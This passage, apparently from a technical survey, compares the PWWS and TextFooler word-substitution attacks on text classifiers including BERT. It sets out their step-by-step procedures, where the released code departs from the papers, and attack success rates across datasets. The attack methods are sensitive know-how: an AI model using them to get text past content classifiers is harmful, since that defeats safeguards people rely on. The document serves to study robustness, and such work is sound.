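5. Go down the list and insert each word's chosen replacement, leaving the earlier replacements in place. Stop as soon as the predicted label changes.

The published pseudocode does not handle failed attacks. If the label never changes, the attack replaces every word that has a candidate and ends with a text that the victim model still classifies correctly.

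PWWS also doesn't stop in step 3 when it finds a single swap that flips the label. It scores the remaining words and may then replace a different one first. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90. The best replacement for word A lowers this by 0.41, to 0.49, which flips the label. The best replacement for word B lowers it by 0.38, to 0.52. If B's saliency gives it 1.2 times the softmax weight of A, B ranks first (1.2 × 0.38 = 0.456, against 0.41). PWWS replaces B, and because the label hasn't changed, it then replaces A as well, even though replacing A alone would have been enough.

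One of the published attacks was on a bidirectional LSTM that had read a favourable IMDB review. It needed one swap:

- **Original:** "Ah man this movie was funny as hell, yet strange." (positive, 96.7%)
- **Altered:** "Ah man this movie was laughable as hell, yet strange." (negative, 74.8%)

Both words describe something that makes people laugh, but a critic who calls a film laughable usually means it is ridiculous. The review later recommends the film highly, so a person would still call it positive. In a review of a television series, PWWS replaced "great" with "big", as in the toy example, and the word-level CNN's prediction changed from positive (60%) to negative (88%).

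### Neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings

TextFooler looks for candidate replacements among words with similar vectors, or embeddings. Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms because words used in similar contexts, including antonyms such as "good" and "bad", end up with similar vectors. TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted after training to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart.

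The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For each word to be replaced, TextFooler takes as candidates the N words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to that word's vector, as long as the similarity exceeds a minimum δ. Jin and colleagues set N to 50 and δ to 0.7. They note that a larger N or a smaller δ would give the attack more candidates but preserve less of the meaning.

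Few English words have close to 50 synonyms, so a list of 50 nearest neighbours also takes in more loosely related words, and only δ keeps them out. Each spelling has a single vector, so the vectors don't separate a word's senses. Jin and colleagues give the example of "One man shows the ransom money to the other", in which TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify". The two words are related when "show" means giving evidence that something is true, but here it means letting someone see an object.

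TextFooler does not treat names specially. In a review that compared a film to "a south of the border melrose place", it changed the name of the television series *Melrose Place* to "melrose spot".

### The TextFooler procedure

TextFooler collects and tests candidates for one word at a time:

1. Rank the words by deletion score.
2. Remove stop words (very common words such as "the" and "when") from the ranking.
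3. Take the highest-ranked word that is left and collect up to 50 neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings.
4. Discard the candidates whose part of speech differs from that of the word.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the current text, which includes any earlier swaps. Measure how similar the result is to the text before the swap, using the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that turns a text into a vector. Discard the candidates that fall below a threshold ε.
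6. Query the victim on each text that survives.
7. If any candidate changes the predicted label, choose the one among them whose text is most similar to the original, and stop.
8. Otherwise, find the candidate that gives the correct label the lowest probability. Keep it if that probability is lower than before the swap, and leave the word alone if it isn't. Return to step 3 for the next word.

If the words run out before the label changes, the attack fails and returns nothing.

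Step 2 is meant to protect the grammar, but it also protects some of the meaning. The stop-word list in TextFooler's released code includes "not", "no", "never" and "without", so the attack can't reverse "not good" by replacing the negation. "Hardly" isn't on the list, so the attack can still replace it in a phrase such as "hardly dull". The list also includes "empty", so the attack can't replace that word even when a critic uses it to give an opinion of a film. In the published pseudocode, the attack removes stop words only after scoring them, which uses a query for each one.

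The part-of-speech filter in step 4 distinguishes nouns from verbs but doesn't check that the new word has the right form. In an SNLI hypothesis, "The boys are in band uniforms" became "The boys are in band garment", which replaced a plural noun with a singular one. The filter also relies on a program to assign parts of speech, and many words have more than one. TextFooler changed "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle", which Jin and colleagues attributed to "biking" being both a noun and a verb.

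Step 7 is the only point at which TextFooler can choose a less damaging replacement over a more damaging one. In the toy review, after the attack has changed "great" to "big", "clever" could have a third candidate, "ingenious", with a weight of 0. "Cunning" lowers the probability of the positive label to 0.109 and "ingenious" only to 0.475, but both flip the label. If "big film, ingenious script" has the higher USE similarity to the original, TextFooler uses "ingenious". PWWS would still use "cunning", because it always takes the candidate that causes the largest drop.

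Jin and colleagues' best-known example is an attack on an LSTM trained on MR:

- **Original:** "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." (negative)
- **Altered:** "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." (positive)

This took three swaps in a twelve-word sentence. Replacing "contrived" with "engineered" may have worked because "contrived" is a common complaint about film plots and "engineered" isn't. A person would read both sentences as complaints, though "engineered circumstances" is an odd phrase.

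### Choosing before or during the attack

PWWS chooses every replacement before changing the text. In the sentence above, it would therefore test the candidates for "situations" next to "contrived", even if it had replaced "contrived" by the time it inserted one. TextFooler would test them next to "engineered", the word that had already replaced "contrived".

PWWS and TextFooler also differ greatly in how they check replacements. Both start from candidates that ignore context. TextFooler then applies a similarity filter that can remove unsuitable ones, although it failed to remove "testify", which made a sentence about ransom money absurd. PWWS has no similarity filter and relies entirely on WordNet. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared four attacks that replace words. PWWS was the only one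 with no constraint beyond its candidate set, and the only one that doesn't try to keep the text similar on the last swap.

The PWWS article doesn't mention stop words. In the question about Hess trucks, PWWS changed "about more than what you paid" to "well more than what you paid". TextFooler would not have made this change, because "about" is on its stop-word list.

### TextFooler's thresholds in print and in code

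TextFooler's released code differs from its published description, so an implementation based on the description alone will be a different attack. The best record of the differences is in TextAttack, an open-source Python library that reimplements published attacks as "recipes". Its developers added comments to the TextFooler recipe wherever they found a disagreement between the article and the code.

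The first disagreement is about δ, the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement. The article gives 0.7, but according to TextAttack's comment, analysis of the released code and "some empirical results" show that the value is 0.5. The lower value allows an angle of up to 60 degrees between word vectors instead of 46, which lets in words that the article's threshold would exclude. Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues also give 0.5, but neither confirms it independently, because Morris led the work on TextAttack and Hauser and colleagues used it to run their attacks. Still, the 0.5 comes from the code that Jin and colleagues released, so they probably used it for their published results.

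The sentence threshold ε has a stranger history. The article calls it only a "preset threshold" and describes the measure as cosine similarity. The code uses angular similarity, which should be

angular similarity = 1 − θ/π

where θ is the angle between the two USE vectors in radians. TextAttack's developers found that TextFooler's code leaves out the division by π. It requires 1 − θ ≥ 0.5, so θ can be at most 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The correct formula turns this into a minimum of

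1 − 0.5/π = 0.841

and the equivalent cosine similarity is cos(0.5) = 0.878, the figure that Hauser and colleagues give.

The missing division by π made the sentence filter stricter. With the division, a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed angles up to 90 degrees, or any cosine similarity of 0 or more, and the filter would have removed very little. The code is therefore looser on single words than the article describes, and stricter on sentences than its formula was presumably meant to be.

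Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, ran TextFooler with TextAttack's standard settings but listed the minimum angular similarity as 0.5, when the actual setting is 0.841. They probably copied the 0.5 from the comment above the setting.

TextAttack's version compares a 15-word window, rather than the whole text, before and after the swap. The window consists of the swapped word and seven words on each side. One changed word would hardly change the vector for a full IMDB review, but it can change the vector for 15 words a lot. The recipe skips the filter for texts shorter than 15 words. That includes some MR sentences, and would include nearly all of SNLI if the filter counted only the hypothesis.

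The article is also inconsistent about which text each swap is compared with. In its prose, TextFooler measures similarity to the source text, but in its pseudocode, it measures similarity to the current text, which includes all earlier swaps. TextAttack follows the pseudocode. The limit of 29 degrees therefore applies to each swap separately. Two swaps in the same stretch of text could both pass and together turn its vector by up to 57 degrees, which is a cosine similarity of 0.54.

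| Setting | TextFooler as published | TextAttack's version |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours per word | 50 | 50 |
| Minimum word similarity (cosine) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Part of speech | Must match | Must match, but nouns and verbs may replace each other |
| Minimum sentence similarity | ε, no value given | 0.841 angular (0.878 cosine) |
| Text to compare with | Original in the prose, current text in the pseudocode | Current text |
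| Extent of the comparison | Whole text | 15 words around the swap, no check on shorter texts |
| Deletion that flips the label | Score includes the rise in the new label | No extra term |

The exception for nouns and verbs would let "motorcycle" replace "biking" even if the tagger labelled both words correctly. The last row comes from TextAttack's ranking code, which gives each shortened text a single score and ranks the words by those scores. This scoring can change the ranking only when there are three or more labels. According to a comment in that code, TextFooler ranks words with the unknown token, but the recipe uses deletion, as the article does.

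### TextAttack's version of PWWS

TextAttack's PWWS recipe leaves out the named-entity swap because, according to the developers, the swap requires the full dataset and the correct labels in advance. Without it, the recipe can't turn a score of 1/10 into a 7, and it fits the black-box setting better than the original does. The recipe also adds a rule against changing stop words. Like the original, it has no similarity or part-of-speech filter.

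TextAttack's code for generating the candidates, *Word Swap by swapping synonyms in WordNet*, collects single-word synonyms from every sense of a word, regardless of part of speech. The candidates for the noun "book" therefore include "reserve", which is a synonym only of the verb.

The ranking differs too. Where the article multiplies a word's softmax weight by ΔP\*, TextAttack multiplies it by the score of the altered text and doesn't subtract the score of the original. If that score is one minus the probability of the correct label, the change adds the same constant, 1 − P(y|x), to every word's ΔP\*. This hardly matters when the victim starts out 99% confident. At 60%, the constant is 0.40 and can reverse the order of two words:

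| Word | Softmax weight relative to B | ΔP\* | Relative H in the article | Relative H in TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.22 | 0.10 | 0.122 | 0.610 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.550 |

The article's formula ranks B first because replacing it lowers the probability of the correct class more. TextAttack's version ranks A first because it gives saliency more weight than Ren and colleagues intended.

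The recipe also seems to drop the defining feature of PWWS, which is choosing every replacement in advance. TextAttack's ranking function tests all the candidates to compute the scores but returns only the order of the words, so the attack has to choose the replacements again. It presumably does this on the current text, as in Yoo and colleagues' pseudocode. If so, earlier swaps can affect later choices in this version of PWWS.

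TextAttack's PWWS and TextFooler recipes differ in their candidate replacements, their filters and the order in which they try words. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing recipes directly because a higher success rate could come from a better search, better candidates or looser constraints.

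## What the original tests showed

In 2019, Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on convolutional networks and LSTMs, but not on BERT. Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on all three. Both attacks brought some classifiers close to zero accuracy, but the results varied widely between datasets.

### PWWS on CNNs and LSTMs

Ren and colleagues generated 2,000 adversarial examples with PWWS and compared each classifier's accuracy on the original and altered texts. The success rates below follow from those accuracies.

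| Dataset (labels) | Victim | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (2) | Word-level CNN | 86.55% | 5.50% | 93.6% | 3.81% |
| IMDB (2) | Bidirectional LSTM | 84.86% | 2.00% | 97.6% | 3.38% |
| AG News (4) | Character-level CNN | 89.70% | 56.30% | 37.2% | 18.93% |
| AG News (4) | Word-level CNN | 90.56% | 56.72% | 37.4% | 16.76% |
| Yahoo! Answers (10) | LSTM | 92.00% | 53.00% | 42.4% | 35.10% |
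| Yahoo! Answers (10) | Word-level CNN | 96.01% | 57.71% | 39.9% | 25.43% |

PWWS changed the classifier's label for almost every film review while replacing fewer than 4% of the words. On the two topic datasets, it failed more often than it succeeded and replaced a much larger share of the text. The replacement rates may include failed attacks, in which PWWS replaces every word that has a candidate substitute. If so, successful attacks on news stories and questions replaced a smaller share of the words than these rates suggest.

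Some of the article's figures are inconsistent. Ren and colleagues give the average drop on IMDB as 81.05 percentage points, but that is the drop for the CNN alone, and the average for both networks is 81.96. They also took 100 texts per victim model for a comparison with human readers, and the attack did much worse on these. Accuracy on the altered texts was 22% for the IMDB CNN, 12% for the LSTM and 69% for the character-level CNN. The IMDB CNN's accuracy in the main test was 5.5%, and chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large in a sample of 100, so something else about the texts or the attack must have differed.

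The starting accuracies on Yahoo! Answers also look too high. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) reports 68.4% for a CNN, 71.6% for an LSTM and only 77.7% for BERT on the same ten topics. Ren and colleagues may have used an easier subset of the questions. If so, their after-attack figures are weak evidence about the full dataset.

### TextFooler on BERT

Jin and colleagues drew 1,000 test examples from each dataset. Besides the datasets described earlier, they used one from a Kaggle competition, here called Fake News. Its articles are labeled real or fake and average 885 words. The table shows the results for BERT. The word counts are approximate because each is the average replacement rate times the average length.

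| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words replaced | Approximate count | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 1.5 | 60 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 1.7 | 78 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 82.1% | 8.3% | 14.6% | 1.8 | 86 |
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 3 | 166 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 9 | 357 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 21 | 827 |
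| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 13 | 1,134 |
| Fake News | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 104 | 4,403 |

The CNN trained on IMDB was the only model whose accuracy fell to 0.0% under attack. On the same 1,000 IMDB reviews, the LSTM's after-attack accuracy was 0.3% and BERT's was 13.6%. BERT's lowest after-attack accuracy on any dataset was 4.0%, on SNLI.

BERT was more accurate under attack than the CNN and the LSTM on all five classification datasets. On MR, for example, its accuracy was 11.5%, compared with 2.8% for the CNN and 3.1% for the LSTM. BERT had no such advantage on SNLI, where its 4.0% was between InferSent's 3.5% and ESIM's 5.1%.

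Under after-attack accuracy, a text counts as an error if the attack finds a single version that flips the label, even if BERT would classify thousands of other versions correctly. BERT's 13.6% on film reviews is below the 50% expected from random guessing, but it doesn't measure how well BERT handles a typical altered review.

The article's summaries are less precise than its tables. The introduction says that the attack reduced accuracy to below 10% for "almost all" models on all tasks, but for BERT this is true in only four of the eight rows. The results section correctly gives a limit of 15%, with Fake News as the exception. It also says BERT's classification accuracy fell by a factor of five to seven, but on Yelp it fell by a factor of almost 15.

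With 1,000 examples per dataset, sampling error is around two percentage points either way. The results for MR, AG News and IMDB are within 2.1 points of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance.

TextFooler spends most of its queries testing replacements. For an average IMDB review, scoring the words takes about 216 of the 1,134 queries. The other 918 or so average about 70 per replaced word. That is more than the limit of 50 candidates per word, so TextFooler must also have spent queries on words it left unchanged or on attacks that failed.

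### PWWS on BERT

Hauser and colleagues ran PWWS against BERT in 2021, on 1,000 AG News texts and 1,000 Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. It succeeded on 64.95% of the news texts and 92.23% of the reviews, which means BERT's accuracy fell from 94.57% to about 33% on AG News and from 97.31% to about 8% on Yelp. They used TextAttack's version of PWWS, which leaves out the named-entity swap, so PWWS can defeat BERT on most short reviews with WordNet synonyms alone. Many later tests rely on the same library. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), for example, uses TextAttack's default settings to test defended models.

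*Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) covers more datasets, using 500 texts from each and the same size of BERT. It averages the replacement rate over successful attacks only.

| Dataset | Average length | PWWS: success | PWWS: words replaced | PWWS: queries | TextFooler: success | TextFooler: words replaced | TextFooler: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
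| MR | 18 | 82.0% | 15.0% | 143 | 88.7% | 20.0% | 115 |
| AG News | 39 | 57.1% | 18.3% | 367 | 84.2% | 24.6% | 342 |
| Yelp | 136 | 94.3% | 7.6% | 1,036 | 92.8% | 10.8% | 460 |
| IMDB | 243 | 97.6% | 4.5% | 1,672 | 98.9% | 8.5% | 706 |

Oddly, PWWS did better against BERT on AG News in both of these tests than it had against Ren and colleagues' CNNs, where its success rate was only 37%. BERT is unlikely to be the weaker model, since PWWS fooled an LSTM more often than BERT in the 2022 tests (78.3% against 57.1%). The original PWWS experiments probably understate how well the attack works on news texts. One possible reason is that TextAttack's version seems to choose each replacement again using the text as changed so far, while the original chooses all replacements in advance.

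The query counts, which Ren and colleagues didn't report, fit the query formulas. PWWS tests every candidate for every word, so it uses about seven to nine queries per word whatever the length of the text. TextFooler uses nearly nine queries per word on AG News but only three on IMDB, because it can stop long before the end of its ranked list of words. Its advantage on long reviews is smaller than in the earlier example with five candidates per word, because it can test up to 50 for each word it reaches.

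PWWS also works on entailment. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) reports a 96.8% success rate against BERT on MultiNLI, with 190 queries per example. This version of PWWS changed only the premise and replaced each word with one of the same part of speech.

### Text length and type of task

Longer texts offer more places to swap a word, so attacks on them should succeed more often. MR and IMDB provide the cleanest comparison because both consist of text from film reviews, labeled positive or negative. In the 2022 tests, both attacks had success rates at least ten percentage points higher on IMDB's full reviews than on MR's single sentences.

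Jin and colleagues' results don't show this pattern. Their success rates against BERT were 86.6% on MR and 85.0% on IMDB. The IMDB figure may be the unusual one, because *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* also reports a TextFooler success rate of nearly 99% on that dataset. An attack's success rate can evidently differ a lot between two copies of BERT fine-tuned for the same task.

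Long reviews also have low replacement rates. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, found the same pattern with their own attack, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words. They concluded that the victim model's prediction for a long review tends to depend on only a few of its words. The replacement counts only partly support this. PWWS replaced about 11 words in an average IMDB review and about three in an MR sentence, so long reviews took more replacements, and their rate is low mainly because they contain so many other words.

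The Fake News dataset has the longest texts and the highest after-attack accuracy, so text length alone doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler could easily make the classifier label a real article as fake but had much more trouble making it label a fake article as real. An attack on a fake article can fail even with hundreds of words to choose from.

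In entailment tasks, it also matters which part of the input an attacker changes. On SNLI, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 4.0% by replacing 18.5% of the words in the hypothesis, which is one or two words in a hypothesis of eight. Li, Ma and colleagues also report results for attacks on the premises, which average 18 words. There, TextFooler had to replace a third of the words and only reduced accuracy to 20.8%. The longer text was harder to attack, probably because a premise contains details that have nothing to do with the hypothesis. If two dogs are running through a field, there are animals outdoors, and replacing "running" doesn't affect that. A hypothesis has fewer irrelevant details, so a swap there can change the correct answer, as when "kid" becomes "girl". Some of the lost accuracy on SNLI may therefore come from correct predictions that the test counted as errors.

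Ren and colleagues observed that PWWS was less effective on tasks with more than two labels. This is plausible, because with more labels a classifier can still choose the correct one even when it assigns that label a probability well below one half.

The number of labels doesn't predict the results well. SNLI has three labels, yet TextFooler left BERT with a lower accuracy there than on any two-label dataset. TextFooler did about as well on AG News, which has four labels, as on MR, which has two. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, PWWS reduced a CNN's accuracy to 10.3% on Yahoo! Answers, which has ten labels, but only to 37.5% on AG News.

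AG News may also be hard to attack because a news story tends to contain many words that indicate its topic. Hauser and colleagues' experiments with TextFooler fit this explanation. Among successful attacks on the training texts, 26% of those on Yelp changed only one or two words, compared with 11% of those on AG News. The average share of words replaced was 16% on Yelp and 24% on AG News. The experiments used only short Yelp reviews, so text length is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

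### What the success rates leave open

An attack's success rate depends on the combination of the order in which it replaces words, its candidate replacements and its filters. Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues on an LSTM trained on IMDB. TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of the reviews with 5.1% of the words replaced, and the genetic algorithm succeeded on 97.0% with 14.7% replaced. Both take candidates from counter-fitted embeddings, but they search differently, and the genetic algorithm filters candidates with a language model instead of the Universal Sentence Encoder. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference in results is due to the search and how much to the filters.

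Comparisons between PWWS and TextFooler disagree on which attack performs better. Hauser and colleagues found TextFooler 20 points ahead of PWWS on AG News but slightly behind it on Yelp. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) leaves TextFooler out of its comparison because PWWS did better in almost all of the paper's experiments.

The choice of candidate synonyms can affect results as much as the choice of attack. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* combines PWWS with synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings instead of WordNet. This combination reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 92.3% to 40.7%, a much weaker attack than PWWS with WordNet in the later tests. Both original articles test different orders for replacing words, but their main results don't isolate the effect of order.

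The results show that the attacks do more harm than random word replacement would. When the same researchers replaced 10% of the words in AG News texts with arbitrary words from the dictionary, a CNN's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. Most of those replacements would have made no sense, but they did little harm because they weren't chosen for their effect on the classifier.

Neither PWWS nor TextFooler limits how many words it may replace, so an attack counts as successful whenever it causes a wrong prediction, even if it had to replace much of the text. An average replacement rate can hide such cases. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* rejects any result with more than 25% of the words changed. Under that rule, PWWS succeeded against BERT on 73.0% of IMDB reviews, 64.6% of sentences from SST-2 (another set of short film reviews) and 52.7% of SNLI examples.

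The limit is strictest for short texts, since it allows only two changes in a ten-word hypothesis. The limit can't fully explain the lower success rate on IMDB, where successful attacks changed an average of 4.5% of the words. Those tests also excluded texts of more than 100 words, which removed the long reviews that PWWS flips most easily.

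## Does the order matter? Experiments that vary only the ranking

PWWS and TextFooler differ in their candidate substitutions and filters as well as the order in which they replace words, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the order. That takes an experiment that varies only the order. Two such experiments on BERT seem to contradict each other. In one, a random order made the attack fail on most texts, while in the other, a random order did almost as well as ranking by deletion score.

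### A random order with the same number of swaps

Jin and colleagues removed the ranking from TextFooler and replaced randomly chosen words instead. They kept the replacement step and the perturbed-word rate the same. The success rates below follow from the published accuracies.

| Dataset | Words replaced | Accuracy after, ranked | Accuracy after, random | Success, ranked | Success, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
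| MR | 16.7% | 11.5% | 68.3% | 86.6% | 20.6% |
| AG News | 22.0% | 12.5% | 80.8% | 86.7% | 14.2% |
| SNLI | 18.5% | 4.0% | 59.2% | 95.5% | 33.8% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the attack becomes ineffective without the ranking. This holds in their test, but the test conditions are harsh. A ranked attack stops as soon as the label flips, so its perturbed-word rate is roughly the share of words that must change when the most important ones are changed first. On MR, that is about three words in a 20-word sentence. The random attack is also allowed three words, but most of those it picks will probably matter little to the prediction.

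The rate is also an average. TextFooler can use one swap on an easy sentence and six on a hard one. The article doesn't explain how the random attack distributed its swaps across texts. If every text got the average rate, the attack probably had too few swaps to succeed on the hard texts, whichever words it chose.

Random order did best on SNLI, where the rate allows only one or two swaps. An eight-word hypothesis contains few content words, so a random choice has a fair chance of picking an important one.

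### A random order with no limit on swaps

Yoo and colleagues compared search methods more broadly. They attacked BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR. For each model and dataset, they separately tested three sources of candidates: WordNet, counter-fitted embeddings and HowNet, a database that describes word meanings as combinations of basic units. In each of the 15 comparisons, all the searches had the same candidates and filters. An attack could replace each word only once, but there was no limit on the number of words it replaced or queries it made.

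The table shows the results for BERT on MR with HowNet candidates. The query counts are averages over successful attacks. The last two columns cover only the texts that every search flipped. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model (here GPT-2) predicts a text, so a larger rise means less natural wording.

| Search | Success | Queries | Words replaced | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
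| Random order | 48.8% | 49 | 9.93% | 69.5% |
| Deletion ranking | 53.6% | 59 | 7.69% | 46.1% |
| Unknown-token ranking | 53.6% | 58 | 7.77% | 48.0% |
| PWWS ranking | 73.6% | 205 | 6.22% | 37.6% |
| Full greedy search | 78.6% | 214 | 6.14% | 36.5% |

Random order was only 4.8 points behind deletion ranking here. Over all 15 comparisons, the median gap between them was 1.7 points, and with WordNet candidates it never exceeded 0.7 points.

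### Why both results hold

Suppose a sentence has ten replaceable words, and the label flips once the attack has replaced two particular ones. A perfect ranking puts those two first and needs two swaps. An attack that may replace three random words catches both with a probability of only 1 in 15. If it may continue for as long as it likes, it always reaches them in the end, but later. In general, if k of m words are needed, a random order reaches the last of them after an average of

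k(m + 1) / (k + 1)

swaps, which is 7.3 for two words out of ten.

With a limit of three swaps, the two orders would therefore have success rates of 100% and 7%. Without a limit, both would succeed 100% of the time and differ only in the number of words replaced. Real attacks are less clear-cut, but the two experiments show the same pattern. A good order mostly reduces the number of words an attack has to change, which raises the success rate when that number is limited.

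Changing fewer words also does less damage to the text. In the table above, random order raised perplexity by nearly twice as much as PWWS ranking. The true difference is probably larger, because these figures leave out every text on which the random-order attack failed.

Deletion ranking uses far fewer queries than full greedy search on long texts, but it used more than random order in all 15 comparisons. The averages somewhat understate the queries random order needs, because they exclude failed attacks and random order failed on more of the hard texts. Still, scoring the words often uses more queries than it saves, although a perfect ranking can make up the difference. In the ten-word example, with five candidates per word, a random order needs about 38 queries on average. Deletion ranking needs 31 if the full sentence has 20 words and the attack scores every one.

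Order can also affect success when there is no explicit limit on swaps. In the HowNet comparisons, the altered text had to stay close to the original as measured by BERTScore, which compares the vectors BERT gives to the words of two texts. Each wasted swap uses up some of the permitted difference. An attack that starts with unimportant words may therefore have no acceptable replacements left when it reaches the important ones.

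The results for BERT on MR fit this explanation. Full greedy search succeeded on 78.6% of sentences with HowNet candidates and 59.4% with WordNet candidates, so HowNet offered many more ways to flip the label. Deletion ranking did no better with HowNet (53.6%) than with WordNet (54.0%). The three comparisons in which deletion ranking beat random order by more than five points also all used HowNet. The largest gap was for BERT on Yelp, where deletion ranking succeeded on 91.9% of reviews and random order on 72.3%. Yelp reviews are long, which gave random order many chances to pick the wrong word.

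### Which score gives the best order

Deletion and unknown-token scores are practically interchangeable, as their success rates differed by at most 1.6 points in the 15 comparisons. The ranking seems to depend little on whether an unknown token might favour one of the labels or whether deleting a word creates new phrases.

Access to the model's weights doesn't help much either. Yoo and colleagues ranked words by the size of the gradient for each word's vector. Deletion and unknown-token ranking matched or beat this method in 12 of the 15 comparisons. On SNLI with HowNet candidates, attacks using gradient ranking succeeded on 68.4% of examples, compared with 82.6% for random order. A large gradient shows that the prediction is sensitive to small changes in a word's vector, but this is evidently a poor guide to the effect of replacing the word.

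PWWS ranking beat deletion ranking in all 15 comparisons, by a median of 2.4 points and by 20 points for BERT on MR with HowNet candidates. The comparisons test only the order because the benchmark's version of PWWS picks each replacement the same way as the other ranking attacks. The advantage presumably comes from testing the replacements before ranking the words.

PWWS ranking takes more queries, and Yoo and colleagues question whether the extra queries are worthwhile. Full greedy search beat PWWS ranking by an average of about 1.5 points, and on the short texts of MR and SNLI it also used fewer queries in eight of nine comparisons. PWWS ranking did beat full greedy search twice, which can happen because the swap with the largest immediate effect isn't always part of the best combination.

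The choice between these searches depends heavily on text length. The table gives two extremes for BERT, listing the success rate and then the average number of queries.

| Texts and candidates | Random order | Deletion ranking | PWWS ranking | Full greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, HowNet | 72.3%, 279 | 91.9%, 364 | 95.1%, 1,300 | 93.2%, 3,668 |
| SNLI, counter-fitted embeddings | 18.3%, 5 | 18.5%, 22 | 19.8%, 26 | 19.8%, 7 |

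On Yelp, deletion ranking uses a tenth as many queries as full greedy search, and its success rate is only 1.3 points lower. On SNLI, it uses three times as many queries and succeeds slightly less often. Few candidates passed the filters on SNLI, so testing all of them took fewer queries than scoring the words. Most successful attacks on SNLI also needed only one swap, so a good order could not help much.

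Yoo and colleagues also measured success under a range of query budgets. With a very small budget, random and gradient order succeeded more often than deletion and unknown-token ranking because they could start replacing words at once. Deletion and unknown-token ranking overtook random order as the budget grew, and on Yelp and MR full greedy search eventually overtook them. They recommend ranking as the most practical choice for texts longer than a few sentences.

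### Reading order and saliency in the PWWS tests

Ren and colleagues ran a similar experiment on older networks in the original PWWS article. They compared PWWS with an attack that replaces words in reading order and one that ranks them by saliency (the unknown-token score) alone. All three attacks use the same candidates and choose the most damaging one for each word. The table shows accuracy after the attack, with the share of words replaced in brackets.

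| Dataset and victim | Reading order | Saliency only | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-level CNN | 10.00% (15.06%) | 9.64% (14.38%) | 5.50% (3.81%) |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 3.57% (4.34%) | 3.93% (4.68%) | 2.00% (3.38%) |
| AG News, character-level CNN | 58.50% (26.46%) | 62.45% (21.94%) | 56.30% (18.93%) |
| AG News, word-level CNN | 60.70% (20.28%) | 59.70% (20.21%) | 56.72% (16.76%) |
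| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 62.50% (37.14%) | 62.50% (39.75%) | 53.00% (35.10%) |
| Yahoo! Answers, word-level CNN | 69.15% (30.06%) | 66.67% (30.42%) | 57.71% (25.43%) |

The results for the IMDB CNN show most clearly that a good order reduces the number of words an attack replaces. Replacing words in reading order lowered the model's accuracy to 10%, and PWWS lowered it only another 4.5 points. But PWWS replaced about 12 words in an average review, compared with about 49 for reading order.

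Ranking words by saliency alone was little better than replacing them in reading order. It reduced accuracy more on three of the six victim models, less on two, and by the same amount on the LSTM for Yahoo! Answers. Nearly all of the benefit of PWWS must therefore come from the other half of its score, the measured effect of each replacement.

The negative film review whose score PWWS changed from 1/10 to 7 shows why. That one change flipped the CNN's prediction, whereas the reading-order attack needed 19 replacements, including "sleep" to "quietus" and "use" to "manipulation". Saliency ranking needed 16 and left the 1/10 unchanged. Saliency measures only the evidence lost when the bad score is hidden, not the evidence for the positive label that a 7 adds.

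Changing words in reading order fooled the bidirectional LSTM on IMDB after only about 14 changes, compared with 11 for the PWWS order. When a few changes near the start of a long review are enough to fool a classifier, a better ranking can't reduce the number by much.

None of the attacks in these tests limits the number of swaps, and all three, as Ren and colleagues define them, choose every replacement on the original text. An attack that runs through all the words therefore ends with the same text, whatever order it uses. If that final text has the wrong label, all three attacks succeed. Order can affect accuracy only when the final text has the correct label but one attack passed through a misclassified text on the way. Some later swaps must then have pushed the prediction back towards the correct label. PWWS makes its most damaging swaps early, so it is more likely to cross the decision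 boundary before that happens.

Ren and colleagues also tried inserting random synonyms, which left the IMDB CNN with an accuracy of 45.36%. Replacing words in reading order, each with its most damaging synonym, lowered this to 10.00%, a much larger drop than PWWS ranking then added.

### How much a more thorough search adds

If ranking misses many possible attacks, a slower search with the same candidates and filters should find them. Morris and colleagues tested this by attacking BERT on 1,000 MR sentences, using TextFooler's filters with the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues.

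| Search | Success | Words replaced | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's ranking | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| Genetic search | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |

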